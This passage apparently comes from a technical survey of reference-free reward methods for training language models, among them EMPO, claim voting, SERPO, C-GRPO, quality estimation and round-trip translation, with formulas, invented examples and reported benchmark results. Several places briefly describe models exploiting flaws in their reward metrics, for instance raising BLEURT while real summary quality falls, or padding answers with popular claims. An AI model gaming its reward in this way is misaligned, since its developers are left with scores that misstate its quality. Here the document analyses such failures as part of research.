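Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, introduced EMPO (entropy minimised policy optimisation), which turns semantic entropy from an error detector into a training signal. The model draws $G$ samples for a question, and a program groups them by meaning. If $n_i$ samples, including sample $i$ itself, belong to the same group as sample $i$, its reward is

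$$r_i = \frac{n_i}{G}.$$

GRPO then turns the rewards into advantages in the usual way. In the restaurant problem, the five samples that end in 108 each get a reward of 5/8, the two that end in 96 get 2/8, and the one that ends in 90 gets 1/8. The corresponding advantages are +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. TTRL, which rewards only the majority answer, gives +0.77 to the majority and −1.29 to both kinds of mistake, so EMPO penalises an isolated mistake more than TTRL does and a shared mistake less.

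EMPO trains only on questions where the samples disagree to a moderate degree. It measures disagreement by the semantic entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. If the entropy is very high, even the largest group is unreliable. If it is very low, further training risks making the model overconfident. The lower limit can also protect a correct minority. When seven of eight samples agree, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.65, even if it is the only correct one. The entropy in that case is 0.38 (with natural logarithms), so a lower limit of 0.4 would exclude the question.

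Two texts count as having the same meaning if each implies the other. "The factory delivered 40 buses in March" implies "The factory delivered buses in March", but the second does not imply the first, so the two sentences belong in different groups. For mathematics, Zhang and colleagues used simple text patterns to find equal answers. For other subjects, they used a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters, which compared only the final answers. Their experiments therefore grouped short answers, not translations or summaries.

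EMPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 30.7 to 48.1 percent, slightly above the 46.8 percent for GRPO with true answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, EMPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1 to 50.1 percent, but the same model reached 46.8 percent without EMPO when the prompt included five worked examples. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 35.3 percent with the examples and 34.1 percent with EMPO. It had started at 6.8 percent, which is worse than random guessing among ten options, so it had probably often failed to give a usable answer. Much of the gain on this test may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

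### Stable rewards with less detail

Giving every output in a group the same reward prevents small errors in a similarity score from ranking one good paraphrase above another. This probably explains why EMPO gave steadier results than the GRPO version of semantic voting in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. They do not specify how their version of EMPO grouped the translations.

Grouping by meaning can also help with idioms. In the earlier example with "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof", 26 literal translations beat 38 good ones on the consensus score because the good ones varied so much in wording. If the program grouped all 38 by their shared meaning, they would score 38/64, or 0.59, and the literal ones 0.41. This requires a model that can identify "It's all Greek to me" and "I haven't a clue what this is about" as equivalent.

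Because translations with the same meaning receive equal rewards, training does not favour an elegant one over a clumsy one. If all the samples fall into one cluster, or each forms its own, every advantage is 0 and GRPO has no learning signal.

Jiang and colleagues chose DPO pairs by cluster size alone, pairing outputs from the largest and smallest clusters, and this worked badly. They conclude that comparisons between clusters rarely give a meaningful signal. Their clusters came from embeddings, so the smallest one could contain another correct wording, which DPO would then train the model against. Their method also used only one pair per input, while EMPO spreads its rewards over all the samples, so the result is a reason not to build pairs this way but does not refute EMPO.

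EMPO's results on open-ended tasks are weaker than those in mathematics. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, which rewards the structure of a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 prompts that included creative writing, planning and advice. On WildBench, which uses a language model to score responses to real users' requests, EMPO lowered the overall score from 29.9 to 29.2, while their method, used with GRPO, raised it to 39.0. EMPO left the creative writing score unchanged and lowered the score for information and advice from 48.7 to 45.7. In the paper's mathematics experiments, however, EMPO nearly matched training with true answers.

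EMPO did better on a second test, AlpacaEval, which covers general instructions. Its win rate rose from 38.4 to 39.8 percent, a gain smaller than the standard error of 1.7 points. After a correction for response length, the rise was from 24.0 to 27.6 percent. The WildBench result also depends heavily on the judge, with changes ranging from −0.05 to −7.07 points across three judges. Each method had only one training run, so it is unclear whether EMPO helps or harms performance on such tasks.

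Long responses may be hard to group by meaning. Two travel plans or two summaries of an article seldom imply each other, because each usually contains a detail that the other lacks. If each of eight responses forms its own group, they all get a reward of 1/8, the same tie that exact matching produces with paraphrases.

### Rewarding popular claims

Splitting responses into claims gives credit for partial agreement. *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on claims as a baseline for training on health and research questions without reference answers.

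1. The model writes 16 responses.
2. A frozen copy of the starting model lists up to 12 short, checkable claims from each response.
3. A program pools the claims, removes exact duplicates and keeps at most 40.
4. The frozen copy reads each response again and marks which of the pooled claims it clearly states or directly implies.

Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if response $i$ supports claim $j$ and 0 if not. The support for a claim and the reward for a response are

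$$p_j = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_{ij}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{j \in T} A_{ij},$$

where $T$ is the set of claims with $p_j \geq 0.5$ and $|T|$ is their number. The reward is the share of these popular claims that the response contains. If no claim reaches 0.5, $T$ consists of the claims with the most support.

In a case from the paper, a woman in the last three months of pregnancy asks about persistent headaches. The responses below are invented.

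| Claim | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest and drink water. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| The cause is probably stress or hormones. | Yes | Yes | – | – | 0.50 |
| Mention it at your next appointment. | Yes | – | Yes | – | 0.50 |
| See a doctor today. | – | – | – | Yes | 0.25 |
| Have your blood pressure and urine checked. | – | – | – | Yes | 0.25 |
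| **Reward** | **1** | **2/3** | **2/3** | **1/3** | |

Response 4 gives the best advice, because such headaches can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. But it gets the lowest reward, so GRPO would give it an advantage of −1.41. Response 1, which falsely reassures the woman and delays treatment, would get +1.41.

The threshold makes the reward sensitive to small changes in support. If response 3 had also recommended the blood pressure and urine check, support for that claim would have reached 0.5 and the claim would have counted as popular. Response 4's reward would have risen from 1/3 to 1/2.

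Claims below the threshold count neither for nor against a response. The published formula allows a penalty for claims with little support, but Wang and colleagues set it to zero. A model can therefore raise its reward by writing longer answers that cover more of the popular claims, even if those answers also include more claims with little support.

### Results on health and research questions

Wang and colleagues compared the claim vote with a vote on whole responses and with their own method, SERPO (self-evolving rubric policy optimisation), which uses written criteria instead of a vote. A frozen copy of the model writes criteria for each question, and another frozen copy estimates the probability that a response meets each one. The system uses these estimates to store examples of good, middling and bad responses, and regularly prompts the first copy for new criteria that explain the differences.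 It gives more weight to criteria that separate good from bad responses and drops those that repeatedly fail to.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. In the HealthBench and ResearchQA columns, the models trained on the test questions, without answers. The LLMEval-Med column shows how the models trained on HealthBench did on a different medical test. GPT-5.1 graded all three using the benchmarks' official criteria.

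| Training signal | HealthBench | ResearchQA | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.3 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Vote on whole responses | 34.3 | 57.9 | 59.9 |
| Vote on claims | 43.7 | 69.4 | 55.9 |
| SERPO's evolving criteria | 49.8 | 77.6 | 62.5 |
| External judge with official criteria | 56.1 | 82.7 | 60.2 |

On HealthBench, the claim vote achieved about half the gain of the external judge, a 27-billion-parameter model that had the official criteria during training, and SERPO about three quarters. But the claim vote lowered the LLMEval-Med score by 3.9 points, so the model had probably learned habits that suited the training questions better than medical questions in general. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B, both scores rose, from 69.3 to 70.3 on LLMEval-Med and from 44.7 to 60.9 on HealthBench.

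SERPO's advantage depended on renewing the criteria. When the criteria stayed fixed, Qwen3-4B scored 43.5 on HealthBench, about the same as with the claim vote. Its responses across three tests were also 2.3 times as long as the untrained model's, compared with 1.4 times for the full method.

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why the claim vote falls behind. First, omissions persist if most responses share them, as with the urgent examination in the headache example. Second, the signal weakens as the responses become more alike. Once every response contains all the popular claims, they all get a reward of 1 and GRPO has no training signal left. New criteria can still reveal differences in quality then. Both explanations follow from the formula, but Wang and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the responses shared or how similar they became.

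The training curves show other problems. Under both kinds of vote, average response length grew by 79 to 120 percent between the first five and last five passes over the questions, compared with about 36 percent for SERPO. The lack of a penalty for extra claims may explain some of the growth under the claim vote, but not the growth under the whole-response vote. The claim vote's gains were also unstable. In a run that trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and then on ResearchQA, the ResearchQA score peaked at 69.9 during the second stage but ended at 63.8. A developer with no references to check the model against could easily have kept the weaker final version.

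### Limits of the comparison

The whole-response vote was weak, so the jump from 34.3 to 43.7 does not show that claims are a better unit than whole texts. In that vote, the frozen copy discarded most of each response, keeping only its main recommendation in at most 15 words. A program then grouped the recommendations by word overlap, which is the number of words two of them share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. This split up paraphrases. "See your midwife today" and "Contact your doctor right away" share one of eight words, a score of 0.125, when 0.5 was required. A vote based on embeddings of the full responses might have done much better, but Wang and colleagues did not test semantic voting or C-GRPO.

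The claim vote uses a frozen copy of the model to extract claims and judge which responses support them. The copy doesn't change during training, but it can still make mistakes. The program also removes only exact duplicates, so "Rest and drink water" and "Drink water and rest" would remain separate claims. A response that gives this advice would probably get credit for both, so the same advice would count twice.

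### Claims in summaries and translations

For summaries, the main benefit of claim voting would be that each claim could be checked against the article. In the invented drug trial example, three statements appear in more than half the samples, and one of them, about approval, is made up. Claim voting would give a summary with these three statements a reward of 1, but one with all four true statements only 2/3. If a model first removed every claim that the article does not support, both summaries would get 1, and a penalty for unsupported claims would put the accurate one ahead.

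A developer could also use the list of claims to see why a summary got its reward, which a single similarity score does not show. Rare facts such as the liver failure would still earn nothing. Summaries would need a strict length limit, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by adding more popular claims. With 64 samples, the procedure takes about 128 language model runs per article, whereas semantic voting runs a much smaller embedding model 64 times.

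In translation, voting on claims can expose factual errors that barely change the embeddings. The table compares GRPO's advantages for the five invented translations of "A factory delivered 40 buses in March" under each unit of voting. For the last column, the popular claims are that a factory delivered buses, that there were 40 of them, and that it happened in March.

| Sample | Whole-text similarity | Groups with the same meaning | Claims |
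|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$, correct | +0.61 | +0.82 | +0.69 |
| $a_2$, correct | +0.50 | +0.82 | +0.69 |
| $a_3$, correct | +0.46 | +0.82 | +0.69 |
| $a_4$, 14 buses | +0.43 | −1.22 | −0.17 |
| $a_5$, irrelevant | −2.00 | −1.22 | −1.89 |

Both alternatives penalise the wrong number and treat the correct translations equally. Voting on claims also distinguishes a translation with one error from a useless one, which voting on groups does not. The middle column assumes that the program puts translations with "40 buses" and "14 buses" in different groups. If it puts them together, all four translations get +0.50.

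Claim voting suits translation less well than summarisation. Competent translations of a sentence mostly contain the same claims, so they get the same reward. They often differ in grammar, tone or choice of words, which a list of claims does not capture. The formula also ignores unpopular claims, so a translation can add information, which is an error, without losing reward. For example, "The factory delivered 40 buses to Berlin in March" would get the full reward even though the source does not mention Berlin.

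## Agreement compared with similarity to a reference

When human translations or summaries exist for the training inputs, a developer can score each sample by its similarity to a human-written reference, usually just one, instead of its similarity to the model's other samples. Reference similarity and agreement can both use the same measure, such as BLEURT or the cosine of sentence embeddings.

### One human text or many samples

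Ten good translators might well produce ten different translations of a sentence. A reference can therefore be treated as one random draw from the range of good human outputs, just as a sample is a random draw from the model. Let $h$ be the probabilities of the human outputs. A natural ideal score for an output $y$ is its expected similarity to them:

$$u_h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim h}\,[f(y, y')].$$

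Similarity to a single reference is an unbiased estimate of $u_h(y)$, but it is noisy because it depends on one translator's choice of words. The consensus score is much less noisy because it averages over many texts. But those texts come from the model's distribution $\pi$, so the score estimates $u_\pi(y)$ instead of $u_h(y)$, and drawing more samples does not remove the difference.

With some invented numbers, one can see when each is more accurate. Suppose an output's similarity to a random text varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, whether the text comes from a person or from the model. A single reference then typically misses the ideal score by 0.15. Averaging over 31 other samples reduces the noise to 0.027. If the model's distribution shifts the score by 0.10, the total error is

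$$\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.027^2} \approx 0.104,$$

so agreement is more accurate than one reference. With three references, the noise falls to 0.087 and the references are more accurate.

This calculation covers one input, but training uses thousands. Errors due to wording partly cancel over the whole training set, because one translator prefers "begins" and another "starts". A misunderstanding that the model repeats on every similar sentence does not cancel. References therefore have a larger advantage in training than their error on a single input suggests.

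### Mistakes under each reward

The sentences in this table are invented, and ROUGE-L measures the similarity.

| Output | Similarity to the reference | Average similarity to other samples |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors put off the ballot to Thursday. (correct) | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| The council postponed the vote until Tuesday. (wrong day) | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| The meeting begins at half past seven. (correct) | 0.86 | 0.73 |
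| The meeting begins at half past eight. (wrong time) | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For the first pair, the reference is "The council postponed the vote until Thursday." The output with the wrong day shares six of the reference's seven words, so it scores much higher on similarity than the correct paraphrase. The model's other samples are "Councillors delayed the vote to Thursday", "Councillors put off the vote to Thursday" and "The council put off the vote until Thursday". No single phrasing dominates these samples, so agreement ranks the correct output first.

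The second pair are translations of "Die Sitzung beginnt um halb acht". "Halb acht" means half past seven, but a model can easily mistranslate it as "half past eight". Suppose 27 of 30 other samples are "The meeting starts at half past eight" and the remaining three are "The meeting starts at half past seven". Agreement with these samples then gives the translation with the wrong time a higher score. Comparison with the reference, "The meeting starts at half past seven", gives the correct translation a higher score.

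Ichihara and colleagues published real cases of both kinds. The Japanese reference for "No comms yet..." is a clipped phrase, while C-GRPO's output is a polite full sentence. Both are correct, but a measure of shared wording would penalise the difference. The error in the translation of "3 minutes to go..." is easy to spot by comparison with the reference, which means that three minutes remain.

### How far apart the scores can be

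If all similarities lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the two expected scores has a simple limit:

$$|u_\pi(y) - u_h(y)| \leq \mathrm{TV}(\pi, h).$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. If each text from the model is paired with one from a person so that as many pairs as possible are identical, the distance is the share of pairs that differ. The limit holds because identical pairs add the same amount to both scores, and a differing pair can change the similarity by at most 1.

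The limit shrinks in proportion if the similarities cover a narrower range. Suppose every translator of "halb acht" would write the reference's sentence. The model does so in 10 percent of its samples, so the distance is 0.9. The similarities in that example are either 0.714 or 0.857, a range of 0.143, so the limit is 0.129, which is exactly how much the correct translation's score differs.

For exact texts, the distance is usually close to 1 because people and models rarely write the same long sentence, so the limit is of little use. It becomes useful when the similarity measure treats paraphrases alike and counts only differences in meaning. If all human translations and 95 percent of the samples have the right meaning, the distance is 0.05. Two outputs' scores can shift in opposite directions, so agreement is certain to give the same ranking as the human pool only if their scores differ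 by more than 0.10. Agreement is therefore most reliable when the model already writes much as people do and has the least to learn from them.

### References in the C-GRPO experiments

Ichihara and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with references, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The methods used the references in different ways:

- Fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce the human text.
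- For DPO, the model drew 16 samples per input, and the one most similar to the reference under BLEURT became the preferred output, with the least similar as the dispreferred one.
- GRPO rewarded samples using the reference. The paper does not define this reward, but it was evidently BLEURT similarity.
- Best-of-N involved no training. It drew several outputs for each test input and kept the one closest to the test reference, so nobody could use it on a text without a human translation.

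The table shows COMET scores averaged over the three translation directions and ROUGE-L scores for XSum summaries. The ROUGE-L scores differ slightly from the three-run averages given earlier because they come from a separate table.

| Method | Translation, Llama | Translation, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.361 | 0.230 |
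| Fine-tuning on references | 0.793 | 0.678 | 0.487 | 0.258 |
| DPO with references | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.435 | 0.193 |
| GRPO with references | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.478 | 0.167 |
| Best-of-N with test references | 0.803 | 0.697 | 0.346 | 0.238 |
| C-GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.419 | 0.243 |
| C-GRPO, Dr. GRPO variant | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.414 | 0.231 |

The comparison between C-GRPO and GRPO with references comes closest to changing only the pool. Without using human translations, C-GRPO achieved 60 percent of the COMET gain that GRPO achieved with them, averaged over both models, and the Dr. GRPO variant achieved 77 percent. For Llama's summaries, C-GRPO achieved about half the ROUGE-L gain of GRPO with references.

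Training with references did not always give better results. For translation with Mistral, both versions of C-GRPO beat fine-tuning on human translations, and fine-tuning lowered the COMET score for German from 0.657 to 0.645. The Dr. GRPO version also matched DPO with references.

When the pool is a human reference, the model cannot change it, but Mistral's summaries show that the model can still exploit faults in the similarity measure. GRPO with references raised BLEURT from 0.641 to 0.726, by far the largest increase, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.230 to 0.167. DPO with references also raised BLEURT and lowered ROUGE-L, but by less.

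The best-of-N figures for summaries are probably unreliable. Best-of-N selects the sample with the highest BLEURT similarity to the test reference, so it should get the highest BLEURT score possible from a set of samples. Yet for Llama it scored 0.645, slightly below the 0.646 of MBR decoding, which doesn't use the reference. For Mistral it scored below the untrained model.

### References for open-ended answers

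Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that even BLEU works better as a reward than one might expect for questions such as "How should I prepare for a job interview?", which have many good answers that share few words. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references per prompt, the answer with the higher BLEU score was the users' choice 74.2 percent of the time. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1 percent of the time, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, matched it 76.7 percent of the time.

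The quality of the references mattered more than their number. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave over 72 percent agreement with users, but one from Qwen2.5-0.5B gave only 60.9 percent, less than the rule based on length. Going from one strong reference to five added about two points at most, while replacing a strong reference with a weak one lowered agreement by more than 11. For agreement as a reward, this suggests that a large pool of samples may not make up for a weak model, though the average over many samples may be better than any single sample.

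A good reference can still be unsuitable if it differs too much in length from the answers being compared. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 4.5 times as long as the answers and gave 69.5 percent agreement, while Claude's were about 1.6 times as long. Long references contain many word sequences that no answer matches, which probably hides the differences between answers.

BLEU also differs from a consensus score in that it gives credit for a word sequence that appears in any of several references, so an answer can score well by resembling parts of several good texts without being typical of the whole set. This would be risky if the references were the model's own samples, because a wrong answer could get full credit if just one other sample were identical.

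Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for GRPO. From a set of 50,000 prompts, they selected the 5,000 on which the model's first answers scored lowest on BLEU. People wrote about 45 percent of the references in the larger set, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four tests of general instructions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
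|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model for the larger Qwen model and did slightly better for Llama. Scoring with BLEU was also up to 48 times faster. Random rewards helped little or did harm, so GRPO alone does not explain the gains. People who compared the outputs rated BLEU training and reward-model training about equally. Most of the prompts involved writing, where BLEU had matched the reward models' preferences well. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look entirely different.

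Chang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier attempts to use BLEU and similar measures as rewards often led to unstable training or worse text. Their own success may be partly due to stronger starting models and better references.

### Embedding similarity with a threshold

Tibetan has few texts for training language models, and intensive training on a small collection can damage a model's other abilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, tried to limit this damage by rewarding similarity in meaning to a reference. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples so that it could write usable Tibetan. GRPO then drew eight outputs per input, and a separate embedding model, trained on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs, compared each with the reference. If $s$ is the cosine similarity,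 the reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \leq \tau, \\ \dfrac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } s > \tau. \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity the model reached after the first stage. Any output below it gets 0, so training does not distinguish between bad and very bad outputs. This also limits the influence of outliers. Suppose four outputs have similarities of 0.92, 0.90, 0.89 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.8, their rewards become 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0, so the three good outputs are much further apart relative to their distance from the bad one. A consensus score could use the same rule. But if the whole group falls below the threshold, the similarity reward gives no signal.

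During training, the model frequently produced outputs that mixed Chinese and Tibetan. These could score well on the embedding reward because the embedding model places Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning close together. The researchers therefore added a separate reward for outputs in a single, correct script, which a simple program can check. Without this reward, a combination of BLEU and embedding similarity reached an average similarity of 0.231 to the references. With it, the same combination reached 0.618, BLEU alone 0.638 and embedding similarity alone 0.716. The comparison between these three scores favours the embedding reward because embedding similarity was also the evaluation metric.

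Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data produced better translations than training with the embedding reward. Its BLEU score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.601, compared with 0.452 for the embedding reward. GPT-5.2 preferred the fine-tuned model's translations in 59 percent of comparisons and the other model's in 34 percent. But fine-tuning reduced the model's Chinese reading comprehension more, to a score of 41.8, compared with 47.0 after training with the embedding reward.

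For headlines, fine-tuning again scored higher on ROUGE-L, 0.310 to 0.253, but GPT-5.2 preferred the headlines from the model trained with the embedding reward by 51 to 35 percent. The difference between the tasks fits the idea of a noisy reference. An article can have many good headlines, so copying the wording of one is less useful than it is in translation.

### Quality estimation

Because quality estimation uses the source, it could give "half past eight" a low score even when most samples contain that mistake. GRPO could still reinforce the correct time only if at least one sample contained it.

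Some systems combine the two kinds of reward. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trains translation models with a quality score and a rule that checks the output's format. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) reports that the quality score combines BLEU, which needs a reference, with COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that estimates quality without one. *MT-R1-Zero* reports that its 7-billion-parameter models performed about as well as advanced proprietary models of the time, and that the choice of measure strongly affected training.

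Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did without references entirely. They trained NLLB-200, a family of translation models from Meta, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The reward for translating $x$ as $y$ was

$$r(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{\text{LaBSE}}(x, y) + r_{\text{COMET-Kiwi}}(x, y)\right).$$

LaBSE is a multilingual embedding model, and its part of the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the source and the translation. COMET-Kiwi was trained on professional translators' ratings. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.53 on the untrained model's translations, so each added some information that the other lacked.

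Training with quality estimation on about 1,000 English sentences, without translations, improved both models in all 13 target languages, as measured by chrF++, which scores shared character and word sequences out of 100. The smaller model gained 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.1 points when it was fine-tuned for three passes on human translations of the same sentences. Fine-tuning did better in ten languages, and quality estimation did better in Basque, Tibetan and Belarusian. Quality estimation achieved about 80 percent of the average gain from references. This figure is not comparable with C-GRPO's 60 percent, because the models, languages and measures all differ.

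The smaller model improved most at translating into Traditional Chinese, gaining about 4 points. In a blind comparison of 50 translations, human raters preferred the trained model 68 percent of the time and the untrained one 8 percent. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where the model gained between 0.4 and 2 points, raters' preferences did not differ significantly from chance.

The scorer's faults limit what training can achieve. In Arabic, which COMET-Kiwi probably scores less accurately, the smaller model gained only 0.1 points. In Yoruba, the larger model's chrF++ rose slightly while its COMET score fell, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suspect the model had learned to exploit the reward. LaBSE would give an untranslated copy of the source a similarity of 1, so a developer should add a language check like the one used for Tibetan.

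Long training also made the Tibetan score collapse to below 2 points in a run of 10,000 steps, although the best saved version of the model had improved. The rewards within each group had become nearly equal, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turned meaningless differences into large updates, which could also happen with C-GRPO.

Quality estimation can also be used to select training data. In *MERIT*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained a scorer to reproduce experts' ratings of translations into Chinese. The scorer earned a reward of 2 for an exact match, 1 for a rating within 10 points and 0 otherwise. The researchers then fine-tuned a translation model on the examples that the scorer rated highly. This still requires people to rate translations, though not to write new ones.

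### Translating there and back

Round-trip translation uses the source sentence as the reference. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026), an NLLB model translates an English sentence into another language and then back into English. The reward is the chrF++ similarity between the back-translation and the original sentence. This requires neither human translations nor quality estimation models, both of which are scarce for languages such as Dyula and Central Aymara.

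Attia and Fikri tested six languages with 6,000 English sentences. The average chrF++ score for translation out of English rose from 33.5 to 36.5 for the 600-million-parameter model and from 35.5 to 38.2 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. (These averages are calculated from the results for each language, because the printed averages for the untrained models do not match those results.) Back-translation, a standard method that creates training pairs by having a model translate texts from the other language into English, reached 36.2 and 38.4.

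A bad translation can get the full reward for the round trip. Two mistakes can cancel out. For example, a model that mistranslates German clock times might turn "half past seven" into "halb sieben", which means half past six, and then turn it back into "half past seven". A literal translation of an idiom can also be easier to turn back into the original wording than a natural one. A model that copied the English sentence at both steps would get the full reward too. To check for nonsense, Attia and Fikri measured how probable the translations were under separate models of each language. The probability rose for five languages and fell slightly for Bhojpuri.

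They also tried using BLEURT to score the returned English sentence. The model soon learned to produce outputs with high BLEURT scores while its translations into Central Aymara collapsed. Every comparison used a genuine English sentence as the reference, so the failure came from the measure rather than a poor pool of references. Ichihara and colleagues also use BLEURT in C-GRPO but report no such collapse.

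The round trip does not work for summaries. A good summary leaves out most of the article, so nobody could reconstruct the article from it, and rewarding reconstruction would favour longer summaries.

### Adding references to the pool

A developer with a few references could combine the two pools:

$$r(y) = (1 - w)\, S(y) + w\, f(y, y^*),$$

where $S(y)$ is the average similarity to the model's other samples, $y^*$ is the reference and $w$ is its weight. Simply adding the reference to the pool as one more text would have little effect. In the "halb acht" example, it would have a weight of 1/31, and the wrong time would still win by 0.84 to 0.73. The correct time wins only if the reference has a weight above 44 percent.

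A smaller weight on the reference can still reduce the average error. In the invented example used to compare noise and bias, the error is 0.104 with agreement alone and 0.15 with one reference alone. Giving the reference a weight of about one third lowers the error to 0.085, because the reference offsets part of the model's bias and the samples reduce the noise. The best weight depends on the size of the bias, which a developer can estimate only by comparing samples with human texts.

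Ichihara and colleagues tested rewards based on pools of samples and rewards based on references, but not a pool that contained both, so the calculation is only a reason to try combining them. If references exist for just a few hundred inputs, they may be more useful for deciding when to stop training, which requires keeping them out of the reward.

### Choosing a reward

| | Agreement | Similarity to a reference | Quality estimation |
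|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed for training | Source texts | Source texts and a human translation or summary of each | Source texts, plus a scorer that others have trained on human ratings or translations |
| What the score compares | An output with the model's other samples | An output with a human text | A translation with its source |
| Typical failure | Rewards mistakes that most samples share | Penalises good outputs that differ in wording or content from the reference | Rewards translations that suit the scorer's faults, especially in languages it knows poorly |
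| When to prefer it | No references or reliable scorer exist, and the model is usually right but makes varied mistakes | Good references exist for the kind of text the model will produce | References are scarce, but a scorer has proved reliable for the language pair |
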